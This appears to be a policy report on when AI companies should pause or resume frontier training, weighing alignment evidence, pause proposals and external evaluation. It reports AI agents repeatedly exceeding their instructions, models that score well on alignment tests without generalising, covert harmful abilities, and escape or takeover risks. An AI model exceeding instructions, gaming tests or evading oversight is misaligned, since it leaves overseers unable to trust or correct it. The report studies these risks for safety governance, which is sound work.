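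A longer pause would have helped only if OpenAI had used it well. The second halt lasted at most eleven days. Without the October fixes, OpenAI would probably have spent a longer pause working on them, and finding the same fix sooner does no harm by itself, as in the earlier worked example. The extra time would have been more valuable if OpenAI had used it to find out why its agents kept exceeding their instructions and to train them not to.

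The largest planned training run matters most for this reason. In August, OpenAI put it on hold pending more evidence of alignment. In October, OpenAI announced that it had resumed training its most advanced models, citing containment. It is unclear whether this included the largest run. If that run is still on hold, OpenAI has kept its stricter condition and used containment to justify resuming only less ambitious work. If the run went ahead because of better containment alone, OpenAI accepted progress on a problem everyone could see in place of the alignment evidence it had said it needed, much as Wei Dai's argument would predict.

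## What would alignment research have to show before resuming was justified?

When OpenAI put its largest planned training run on hold in August 2026, it wanted more evidence of alignment before going ahead, but it did not specify how much, and there is no agreed answer elsewhere. Researchers can show that a method makes one model behave better on one test, but a company deciding whether to restart needs to know how a stronger model will behave in situations that nobody has tried.

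### From a good result to a safe system

A model may score better on an alignment test without behaving better elsewhere. In Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models in several ways and tested them on fictional dilemmas in which a model could misbehave. Training on cases like those in the test improved the models' scores on it but not their results on separate audits, apparently because the models had learned little beyond how to behave in that kind of story.

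Another kind of training carried over much better. When the researchers trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on the test fell to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from being in the dilemma. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. So alignment training can change how a model behaves in unfamiliar situations, but a better test score alone does not show that it has.

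Such successes are not yet typical. In a December 2026 update on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. His assessment carries some weight because Anthropic has a commercial interest in believing the opposite.

A clean test record also cannot rule out rare failures. If a model passes *n* independent tests without a serious failure, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After ten thousand clean tests, the rate could still be about 1 in 3,300. At that rate, a model given a million tasks would have about 300 serious failures. That might be acceptable if a failure meant a wrong answer about train times, but not if it meant an attempt to escape. The calculation also assumes that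 the tests resemble real work and that the model cannot tell the two apart.

The hardest thing to show is that results from today's models will hold for stronger ones. Developers want to know whether a system will be safe before it can do much damage, so they have to rely partly on tests of weaker systems. In his first essay on pacing, Amodei argued that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because studying alignment on the models of the time was like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". He considers today's models far more informative because they are capable of significant deception or manipulation, which the 2023 models were not. But future systems might differ from today's as much as today's differ from those of 2023, and the same objection would then apply to current results.

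Tests of a weak model also cannot easily distinguish unwillingness from inability. A model that lacks the knowledge to take over a data centre will pass any test of whether it tries, so the result offers little reassurance about a successor that has that knowledge.

Researchers could narrow the gap by writing down, before a company trained a larger model, how an alignment method should affect it and where the method should fail, and then checking. Correct predictions over several generations of models would give some reason to trust their prediction about the next. Researchers could also plant faults in a model and test whether auditors who had not been told about the faults could find them. Auditors who missed half of the planted faults would probably miss some real ones too. This evidence would be much weaker if the next model were a bigger jump than any before it, which is a reason to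 restart in small steps.

### Judging the evidence

Even a very good alignment method would be only part of the case for resuming. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay written in a personal capacity, distinguishes three factors in developing advanced AI safely:

- Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely.
- Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given development is.
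- Capability restraint is the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it.

A new alignment method counts as safety progress, but a company also needs good risk evaluation to tell whether it has made enough progress, and the restraint to hold back if it hasn't. OpenAI's restart of its hacking tests in July 2026 went wrong partly because its staff had no reliable estimate of how many weaknesses remained.

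Risk evaluation may currently be the weakest of the three. Westover (2026), who writes for the AI Futures Project, argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Reviewers would have to rely on contested judgements while companies pressed them to approve. Westover expects companies to continue dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval". If so, a review meant to prevent unsafe restarts could make them look respectable. The same objection applies to OpenAI's proposed safety cases for training.

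Westover also thinks this approach would stop companies too late, because they would plan to stop only when they were close to danger, and stopping may take longer than they expect. Even if a company had a sound safety case for its own model, thieves might copy the methods behind it and use them carelessly. Westover would therefore limit AI research now, with simple rules, and develop a science of risk assessment in the meantime. This is sensible if the danger is close, but somebody would eventually have to decide when the evidence was good enough to relax the rules.

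AI companies hope that AI will speed up safety research. Carlsmith considers this very important because human alignment researchers are scarce and slow. One difficulty is knowing which research to trust. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose one safety proposal from each of 92 pairs. The best model matched the experts' choices 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. With so few pairs, 60% is only just distinguishable from the 50% expected from guessing. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November with newer models, two scored near chance and one scored below it.

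AI systems might still be useful for doing research or checking finished results, because those tasks are different from choosing between proposals. But a company could not use these scores to justify letting AI systems decide which safety work is worth pursuing. The human score is also sobering, since it implies that people would disagree with the experts' choices almost a quarter of the time.

### Proposed conditions for going ahead

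Several groups have proposed conditions for stopping or slowing AI development and for letting it continue. They differ in how much they expect from alignment research, and some of their conditions do not depend on it.

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The protocols had to ensure that systems following them were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". This standard was very demanding for a pause that might last only six months, and the letter did not specify who would decide whether a system met it.

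Later that year, Alaga and Schuett proposed a more mechanical scheme in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause certain work, other developers would pause related work, and all of them would resume only after reaching safety thresholds. The scheme ties each pause to a specific danger, much as regulators did with the Boeing 737 MAX. A danger that the tests miss wouldn't trigger a pause, so the scheme would do little about the illegible problems that worry Dai.

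The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". It sets no minimum or maximum period, and it doesn't specify who would measure the consensus or how many dissenting scientists would be enough to break it. But these conditions protect well against misuse of a safety result, because one company's breakthrough would not amount to a scientific consensus, and even a consensus would not lift the ban without public support.

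MIRI asks for more understanding than any other group here. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) expect that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. MIRI has drafted an international agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips and ban dangerous research. The halt could last for decades. Westover, who wants such a ban, describes its end point as having "a science of how to safely build powerful AI". A method that had worked on every model so far would not be enough if nobody understood why it worked.

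The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* starts with a temporary pause on improving the most capable models, until the government has rules that let training resume. The government might then require companies to spend about 70% of their computing power on serving customers and 25% on safety research that they publish. Alternatively, it might let companies use only models that are at least nine months old for AI research. None of these rules depends on a safety result, so companies could not use a reassuring finding to satisfy them. But the rules also give companies little reason to make any particular model safer.

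In the long run, the AI Futures Project would prefer a ceiling on risk. Outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate how much danger each company would create over a coming period. If the weighted average of their estimates exceeded a limit set by the government, the company would have to become safer or do less. As an example, the group suggests limiting the chance of an existential catastrophe to roughly 1% per month. Three companies that each ran this risk for a year and a half would together have about a 42% chance of causing one. The group admits that this is enormously high. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours.

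The high ceiling reflects the risk level the group thinks the United States could achieve alone while staying ahead of China, starting from a 75% risk at full speed. No one considers that level safe. But a company could meet it and truthfully say it had satisfied the safety rules, which many people would take to mean much more than it did.

The AI Futures Project would much rather have an international deal. Its *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) recommends "Plan A", in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, make AI research public and let companies in several countries advance slowly together. Under this plan, superintelligence arrives in 2040, ten years later than it otherwise would. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview about the plan, development pauses in the mid-2030s, once AI outperforms top human experts, so that people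 can use those systems while they work on the next step.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants to slow development but calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He outlines a law that would require the most advanced AI companies to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, submit to testing and admit embedded outside evaluators. The government could block training or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, explains that the law would also bar companies from training or deploying models beyond set capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

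Amodei also proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day version, during which it can still use the new model for safety and security work. A waiting period gives people time to find faults, but unless someone extends it, it ends on schedule whatever they find. Anthropic has set one condition that depends on results. Parekh reports that it has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect harmful requests. Better classifiers would help prevent misuse, but they wouldn't show whether the models are aligned.

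| Proposal | Who decides? | What would allow development to go ahead? | How long? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 open letter | AI laboratories, or governments if they refuse | Audited protocols that make systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt | At least six months |
| *Coordinated Pausing* | Developers | Reaching safety thresholds for the danger that tests have found | Until they reach the thresholds |
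| 2025 statement | Unspecified | Scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public support | No limit |
| MIRI's halt | A coalition led by the US and China | A science of building powerful AI safely | Possibly decades |
| AI Futures Project's risk ceiling | The US government, using outside assessors' estimates | Estimated risk below a monthly limit | No fixed period |
| AI Futures Project's Plan A | The US and China, with other countries | Slow, public progress under an international deal | Superintelligence in 2040 |
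| Amodei's proposed law | A government body | Outside testing, and safety gains that match capability | A wait of 60 to 90 days before new models help build others |

The positions differ most over the burden of proof. The 2025 statement and MIRI would prohibit building superintelligence until people know how to do it safely. Amodei believes it is possible to build AI safely and writes that Anthropic would stop if it "ever came to believe differently". If the evidence is inconclusive, the first approach would therefore prolong a halt, while the second would let development continue, though more slowly. Since most alignment evidence is inconclusive, the choice between these approaches may matter more than the next few years of research results.

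### Would a year or two be enough?

In his first essay, Amodei wrote that even "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spent it on alignment. He called today's models an almost endless gold mine of insight into what makes AI go right or wrong. In his second essay, he argued that the right choices could make the risks "very small".

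Lifland (2026) replies for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that getting the risk very low would take many years. The group does not think anyone is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with help from AI systems. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the group's executive director, Daniel Kokotajlo, thinks alignment is probably solvable, but not in three months and probably not in time.

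The two sides are partly answering different questions. Suppose a year of research cut the chance of catastrophe from 40% to 20%. Amodei could fairly call that a great reduction, and Lifland could fairly reply that nobody should build something with a one-in-five chance of causing a catastrophe. So the year could be well worth having and still not justify resuming development. Their real disagreement is over Amodei's stronger claim that careful choices can make the risks very small.

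That claim depends on what sort of problem alignment is. If it is mostly careful engineering, a year of finding and fixing faults in capable models could achieve a lot. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but objects that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that good operation and moderate caution will be enough for superintelligence. If controlling superintelligence requires ideas nobody has had yet, more careful work with existing methods might not help much. Kutasov and colleagues' results fit either view. They show that researchers can find better training methods quickly, but also that an inferior method can look good on a test.

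It is also unclear how to secure the year or two. According to Parekh, Amodei thinks that only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and that their lead over China seldom exceeds six to twelve months. A year or two is therefore longer than the lead the United States could give up on its own. Slower American progress would slow China somewhat, because Chinese companies learn from American models. Amodei also wants tighter controls on chip exports. Lifland thinks that getting enough time would probably require an international agreement.

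Current measures fall far short of a year. Lifland estimates how much each would delay two milestones, AI that fully automates AI research and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work:

| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

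These are the middle estimates from a model with very uncertain results, and they assume the waits apply throughout the period of rapid progress. Anthropic has also put off pre-training its next model for at least six weeks. In Lifland's model, this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, an estimate he thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. The six weeks could still help improve security and alignment, which was Anthropic's stated aim.

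A stricter measure might provide the whole year. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that limiting capability research to 15% of companies' computing power from January 2027 would delay the period of explosive AI progress by about a year. They consider this "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to arrange a longer slowdown. If they are right, Amodei's extra time would be best spent partly on diplomacy.

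### Using a lead for last-minute research

Some people who take the danger seriously would rather have careful companies race ahead and do much of the alignment work at the end. The blogger Scott Alexander has defended this as "plan C" in an argument over SURA. SURA, or "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", is the proposal that people who believe their AI company is recklessly building something that could end the world should stop and warn everyone.

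Under plan C, the most safety-minded companies build very powerful AI as far ahead of the others as they can. They then work to make it safe and release it "at the last possible moment" before less careful rivals overtake them, in Alexander's words. In a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander says he would prefer a mutual pause that includes governments or, failing that, a pause among the most safety-minded companies. Plan C is for a world in which both have failed.

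Its main attraction is that researchers could study the dangerous system directly, instead of guessing its behaviour from tests on weaker models, and could use it to help with their research. The AI Futures Project makes a similar point in *How to pace the US frontier*, arguing that extra time is most valuable late in the process, when AI systems are smart enough to contribute. If reckless rivals are going to build the technology anyway, a few months with the dangerous system might be more useful than several years with weaker models.

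Under plan C, however, the release date would depend on rivals' progress rather than the evidence. If the alignment work were still unfinished when a rival caught up, the company would release the system anyway and hope that it was safer than the alternative. The company might have only a few months, the usual gap between American companies, and could lose even that lead if someone stole the model. Kokotajlo's doubts about solving alignment in three months apply here.

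Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that plan C is in practice much the same as a cruder plan to dominate the world with American AI. In both, people decide that they are the good ones and must therefore build powerful AI first. The objection is stronger when several companies reason this way. Each would be racing partly to stay ahead of others that also considered themselves careful, and together they would use up the lead that plan C depends on. Mowshowitz says in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026) that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop, but that the two sides differ less in practice than they appear to.

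Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, suggests that one company stop capabilities research and move staff to alignment and products. If its pause did not persuade others to pause, it would resume training. Alexander's case against stopping alone is weaker against this plan, because the company need not give up its position for good. Irving also doubts that getting a company to promise to pause if others do would always be easier than getting it to pause alone. Such a promise requires managers to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals, which companies seldom do.

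In Irving's plan, a restart would show only that nobody else had stopped. The company could say so openly and would not need to pretend that its alignment research had made the technology safe.

### A pause that no result can end

People who demand very strong evidence before a restart also have to consider what happens if that evidence never arrives. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a rough idea of what people alive today would lose. Suppose they have about 40 years left on average, and superintelligence could extend this to about 1,400 years by keeping their risk of death as low as a healthy young adult's. Building it would then raise their life expectancy unless the chance of catastrophe were above 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

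This figure compares building superintelligence with never building it, so it is an argument against a permanent pause but little help in judging a short one. About 0.75% of the world's people die each year. If the chance of catastrophe is 20%, someone picked at random has an 80% chance of surviving to benefit from superintelligence built today. Waiting a year gives them the same chance if the risk falls to about 19.4%, because 0.9925 × 0.806 is about 0.80. On this simple count, a year of research that lowered the risk by one percentage point would be worth the wait. The count leaves out illness and poverty during that year, as well as future generations, who would lose everything in an extinction.

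Bostrom reaches a compatible conclusion with more elaborate models. He finds that, under many assumptions, the best course for people alive today is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, although a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. His case is therefore strongest against a pause that continues after research has stopped reducing the risk.

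Others fear that a pause would become permanent by accident. The pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that AI progress depends on an enormous flow of investment that would be hard to restart. A pause would probably lead to an "AI winter", a long period of little funding in which only gradual improvements in computer chips would drive progress. wolajacy considers never developing superintelligence worse than even a moderate risk of extinction.

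In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), AI researcher Katja Grace finds this fear baffling. She compares it to a person on fire refusing to let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. She argues that forever is a long time and that people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable. She also thinks regulating AI too much would do minuscule harm compared with regulating it too little.

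History mildly favours Grace. The general pause on recombinant DNA research lasted less than a year, and the pause on funding gain-of-function research lasted about three, though the United States has since banned funding for much gain-of-function research. AI also offers far greater profits than either field. Investors do not seem to panic at a short delay, since Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading after it announced a six-week delay and other safety measures, according to Parekh. But one morning's trading after the announcement of a short delay can't settle what a five-year halt would do. wolajacy may be right that restarting would be slow, but that would not make a pause permanent.

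A temporary pause can also do harm. The policy writer Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, considers it a blunder to halt AI progress and resume later in a worse position. Carlsmith thinks people should try hard to develop the ability to hold AI back, but lists several ways that using that ability could backfire. International control might concentrate power in a few hands, authoritarian countries might gain ground, or a badly run pause might discredit the idea. A restart might also bring the sudden jump in capability that Belrose warned about.

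Carlsmith separates "red-lighting" (halting progress) from "green-lighting" (approving further steps once they are safe enough). Countries could agree on a red light without sharing many secrets, but a green light is harder because an international body would need to examine new systems closely and might have to see algorithms that their owners want to hide. Arranging the halt first and leaving approvals for later would be risky. If some developers began to evade the halt, governments would quickly need a way to approve safer projects, and without one they might have to choose between an unenforceable ban and an uncontrolled restart. Even people who want a very long pause therefore have a reason to work out early what evidence would justify ending it.

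## How can safety organisations stop their results from being used as an excuse?

A safety organisation cannot control what a company does with its results, but it can make them harder to misuse. The argument at the start of this report has four steps: a safety result appears, perceived risk falls, someone lifts a restraint, and this adds more danger than the result removed. The safeguards below act on the first three steps, and none requires researchers to give up alignment work or hide encouraging results.

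### Fixing the criteria first

If a company decides what counts as safe enough after seeing the results, it can usually find a result that qualifies. Setting the criteria beforehand prevents this, because a result that misses them gives nobody grounds for lifting the restraint.

The best evidence that advance commitments change what people report comes from psychology. Some journals offer registered reports, in which they review a study's plan and agree to publish the study before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), by Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens, compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary papers. Of the ordinary papers, 96% reported support for the first hypothesis they tested, compared with 44% of the registered reports. Part of the gap may come from the choice of studies, since many of the registered reports repeated earlier experiments,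 and researchers may prefer the format for ideas they doubt. But the gap is so large that psychologists had probably also been leaving failures unpublished, or adjusting their analyses until they got a positive result.

Before training a model, an alignment team could likewise publish its tests, the pass mark and what it would conclude from a failure, and a journal or funder could promise to publish the outcome either way. When a field publishes almost only successes, a published success is weak evidence that a method works.

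Registered reports make reporting more honest, but they can't make a company obey its own criteria. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a cautionary example. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the first version in 2023 set out capability levels and the protections each would need. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put those protections in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind.

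Anthropic dropped this commitment in version 3.0, on February 24, 2026. Semafor reports that a board member preferred flexible responses over being tied "to the mast", and that an executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is now mostly recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of safety goals, and risk reports with some outside review. By July 8, Anthropic had revised the policy four more times.

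Many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its promise, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. That promise gave way to competition, which was foreseeable in 2023, so it was weakest when keeping it would have required a sacrifice. To its credit, Anthropic keeps earlier versions of the policy online with the changes marked, so anyone can see what it gave up. It also delayed its next model in November 2026, even after dropping the promise. But the condition for going ahead is now much vaguer. In CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), Amodei leaves room for a longer delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", but outsiders have no way to check whether Anthropic ought to be satisfied.

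Anthropic has used advance criteria better elsewhere. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* includes a goal, set in February 2026, of finding ways around the filters that stop its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic aimed to do this at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to look for such weaknesses, by January 1, 2027. It explained how it would measure success and described its confidence as moderate. In October, it declared the goal met after comparing its automated system with bounties on its biological weapons filters. This goal was much easier to check than a promise to make progress, but Anthropic assessed the result itself, and no decision to resume development depended on it.

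Criteria are harder to drop if someone outside the company, such as a regulator, has to agree to any change.

### Saying what a result does not show

Stating the limits of a result clearly acts on the second step, by keeping people from overestimating how far the danger has fallen. The geoengineering studies offer some indirect evidence that this works. An enthusiastic text weakened readers' support for emission cuts, but a neutral text that mentioned the risks did not. Those readers were members of the public, and company directors may react differently.

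Safety organisations also have to state the limits of their results where people will see them, and not only in the full report. The *Reactor Safety Study*, for example, included later cancer deaths only in its full report.

Outside evaluators have begun to describe the limits of their work in detail. A table in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) separates the important evidence that METR could discuss from the evidence it could not. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), OpenAI has agreed to let the safety lab publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work at OpenAI.

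Even so, qualifications can disappear between a technical report and its public version. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private report. The central estimate in that report was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both descriptions are accurate, but the published one sounds more reassuring.

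A company may also admit a limitation and then carry on as if it didn't matter. In its August risk report, Anthropic argued that its models probably lacked strong covert abilities, meaning that they could not do much harm without leaving signs in their reasoning or actions. It acknowledged that it might be wrong, and that many of its other claims would then fail too. Mowshowitz complains in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company several times concedes an objection without changing its conclusions. That is slightly harsh here, because Anthropic raised its overall risk rating from "very low" to "low" to allow for uncertainty, and Mowshowitz agreed with that rating.

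A statement of a result's limitations is most useful when it specifies a decision the result does not support. "More research is needed" gives a director less to act on than "this result does not support training a larger model".

Researchers can list the problems that their result leaves open, including the ones that leaders tend to overlook. In the discussion of *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Dai suggested that the most important hidden problem may be that decision-makers don't realise they shouldn't rely only on the status of the problems they understand. A list of open problems can remind them of this if researchers also say that it is incomplete. But if every paper carries the same paragraph, people will soon skip it.

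### Letting someone else certify safety

People who have spent a year on an alignment method want it to work, and so does the company that pays them. If someone outside the company judges whether the method is good enough, wishful thinking is less likely to lower the perceived risk. If that judge can also refuse permission, the company's own opinion is not enough to lift the restraint.

METR (2026) provided a good example when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report. The report argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR agreed, but did not think Anthropic had adequately supported the conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey with a small sample and crude questions, and had counted a missing answer as negative. METR based its agreement on other evidence,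 including its own tests. A company that reaches the right conclusion about one model through bad reasoning may reach the wrong one about the next model if it reasons the same way.

Evaluators have since started working inside the companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main reason for this, which is that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. In September 2026, Amodei promised outside evaluators "employee-like" access to Anthropic, and Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. The arrangements that followed differ considerably:

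| Evaluator | Staff and time | Access | What the company can redact | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people on site by October | Employee-like, including internal tools | Any non-public information, in the November report | No veto; METR can disclose that redactions occurred |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Two reports; Apollo can explain how redactions affect them |
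| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models and selected alignment tests | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

METR has by far the best access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the METR team company equipment and workspace. For the November report, METR staff held about fifteen interviews over eleven weeks and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

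OpenAI's terms are narrower than Altman's promise suggested. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read its internal Slack messages. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Its description of the field is fair, since Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) also acknowledges that there are no standards for access or reporting and no settled way to pay for independent evaluation.

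The difference in redaction is smaller. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, as Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR's right to disclose the redactions is valuable because it lets readers know that they are relying on METR's judgement, though they still can't check that judgement.

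Under the restriction in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the findings most relevant to a restart could be the ones that Transluce cannot publish, because a decision to resume training usually concerns a model that the public has never seen. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version of the findings.

METR's planned work at OpenAI bears more directly on whether to resume development. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's plan to have METR look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. METR will rely on records from that run, so its findings cannot help OpenAI decide whether to start it, though they could inform the next decision.

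Some other arrangements mix evaluation with different work. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers make improvements, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) specifies that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Yet one of Anthropic's evaluators is Accenture, a consultancy that helps businesses adopt AI, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in building up evaluation over five years.

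A bigger weakness is that none of these evaluators appears to have the power to stop a training run. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to Amodei's comparison with the supervisors who work inside banks, because banks admit those supervisors only when governments make them. Without government enforcement, Karpf expects something more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to keep Enron in check. Pay adds to the problem. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and predicts that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the people beside them will eventually apply to join them. Karpf also cites the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has.

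METR's conduct so far is better than this criticism would predict. It publicly faulted Anthropic's evidence in May and disclosed the redactions in November. But Anthropic didn't have to give up anything valuable because of either report, so nobody yet knows how the arrangement would work if a bad finding could delay an important model. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which may slow the movement of evaluators into company jobs but would not give an evaluator the power to say no.

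### Giving more than one reason for restraint

Wei Dai criticised MIRI for relying too heavily in its public case on the claim that alignment is unsolved. A campaign that gives several reasons for restraint is less vulnerable to this use of safety results, because people can accept that one danger has shrunk and still see other reasons to hold back. This weakens the link between the second step and the third.

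The nuclear tests of the 1950s illustrate the problem. Fear of fallout was a strong reason to stop testing, and a cleaner bomb directly addressed that fear, but it didn't address the objection that testing fed the arms race.

MIRI is better protected against this than Dai's criticism might suggest, because it demands a science of building powerful AI safely, which one successful method would not provide. But most people will never read MIRI's draft treaty. If they have heard only that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, a company can answer that objection by announcing that it now knows how.

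An organisation could say from the start that resuming development requires several conditions to be met, such as reliable alignment, protection against theft, a sound way of estimating the remaining risk and legitimate control over the system. An alignment result would then satisfy only one of them. PauseAI and the 2025 superintelligence statement already set political as well as technical conditions.

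There is little direct evidence that such campaigns survive a technical breakthrough better, since nobody has yet announced a breakthrough convincing enough to test them. A long list is also harder to remember, and a weak item can discredit the strong ones. For example, people who agree about the danger of an AI takeover may disagree about gradual disempowerment. An organisation should therefore list only the conditions it would insist on, and review the list as leaders' understanding changes. Dai has found that some of the problems on the follow-up list have become more widely understood, while others are still obscure to many important groups.

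### Correcting misuse and protecting dissent

When a company overstates a result, the researchers who produced it are usually the most credible people to object. Like a statement of limits, a correction acts on the second step, but it comes only after the exaggeration has begun to spread. A late correction does much less good, as with the *Reactor Safety Study*.

Safety organisations can change the record by issuing corrections sooner. After METR criticised the evidence in Anthropic's February report, METR prepared a second review based on the changes it expected Anthropic to make, and published both reviews. This is easier if researchers secure the right to respond before they begin the work. Transluce, for instance, will report what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. It can also take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the board committee.

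Employees often know about an exaggerated claim before anyone else does, and they risk more than outsiders by disputing it. Anthropic has a policy for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy and preventing retaliation against those who do. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, also protects some safety staff who report a serious danger. These protections may not help someone who reports a misleading press release, because it might not break any safety rule. When a company removes a commitment from its policy, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause, staff can no longer report a breach of it.

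The dissenting reports in OpenAI's proposed safety cases are useful because they make disagreement part of someone's job, so nobody has to volunteer as a whistleblower. However, the dissenter still depends on OpenAI for a salary and perhaps a promotion.

Outside evaluators could give worried employees another way to raise concerns, but OpenAI restricts this. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before having a substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in keeping rumours out of a published assessment, but an employee who disputes one of its safety claims might not want the company to know about the conversation.

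It is hard to judge how well any of these protections work. If nobody has used a reporting policy, the staff may have had no complaints, or they may not have trusted it.

### Pressure during a pause

A good alignment result normally leads to a publication, but during a pause it could also let a company resume work worth billions. Everyone at the company will know they are waiting for the alignment team. Under that pressure, researchers may choose easier tests, stop looking for faults too early or describe a doubtful result as a success.

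Anthropic's current delay may create some of this pressure, since its staff have until January to make progress that satisfies Amodei. Investors welcomed the short delay (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*) but might be less patient if Anthropic kept extending it.

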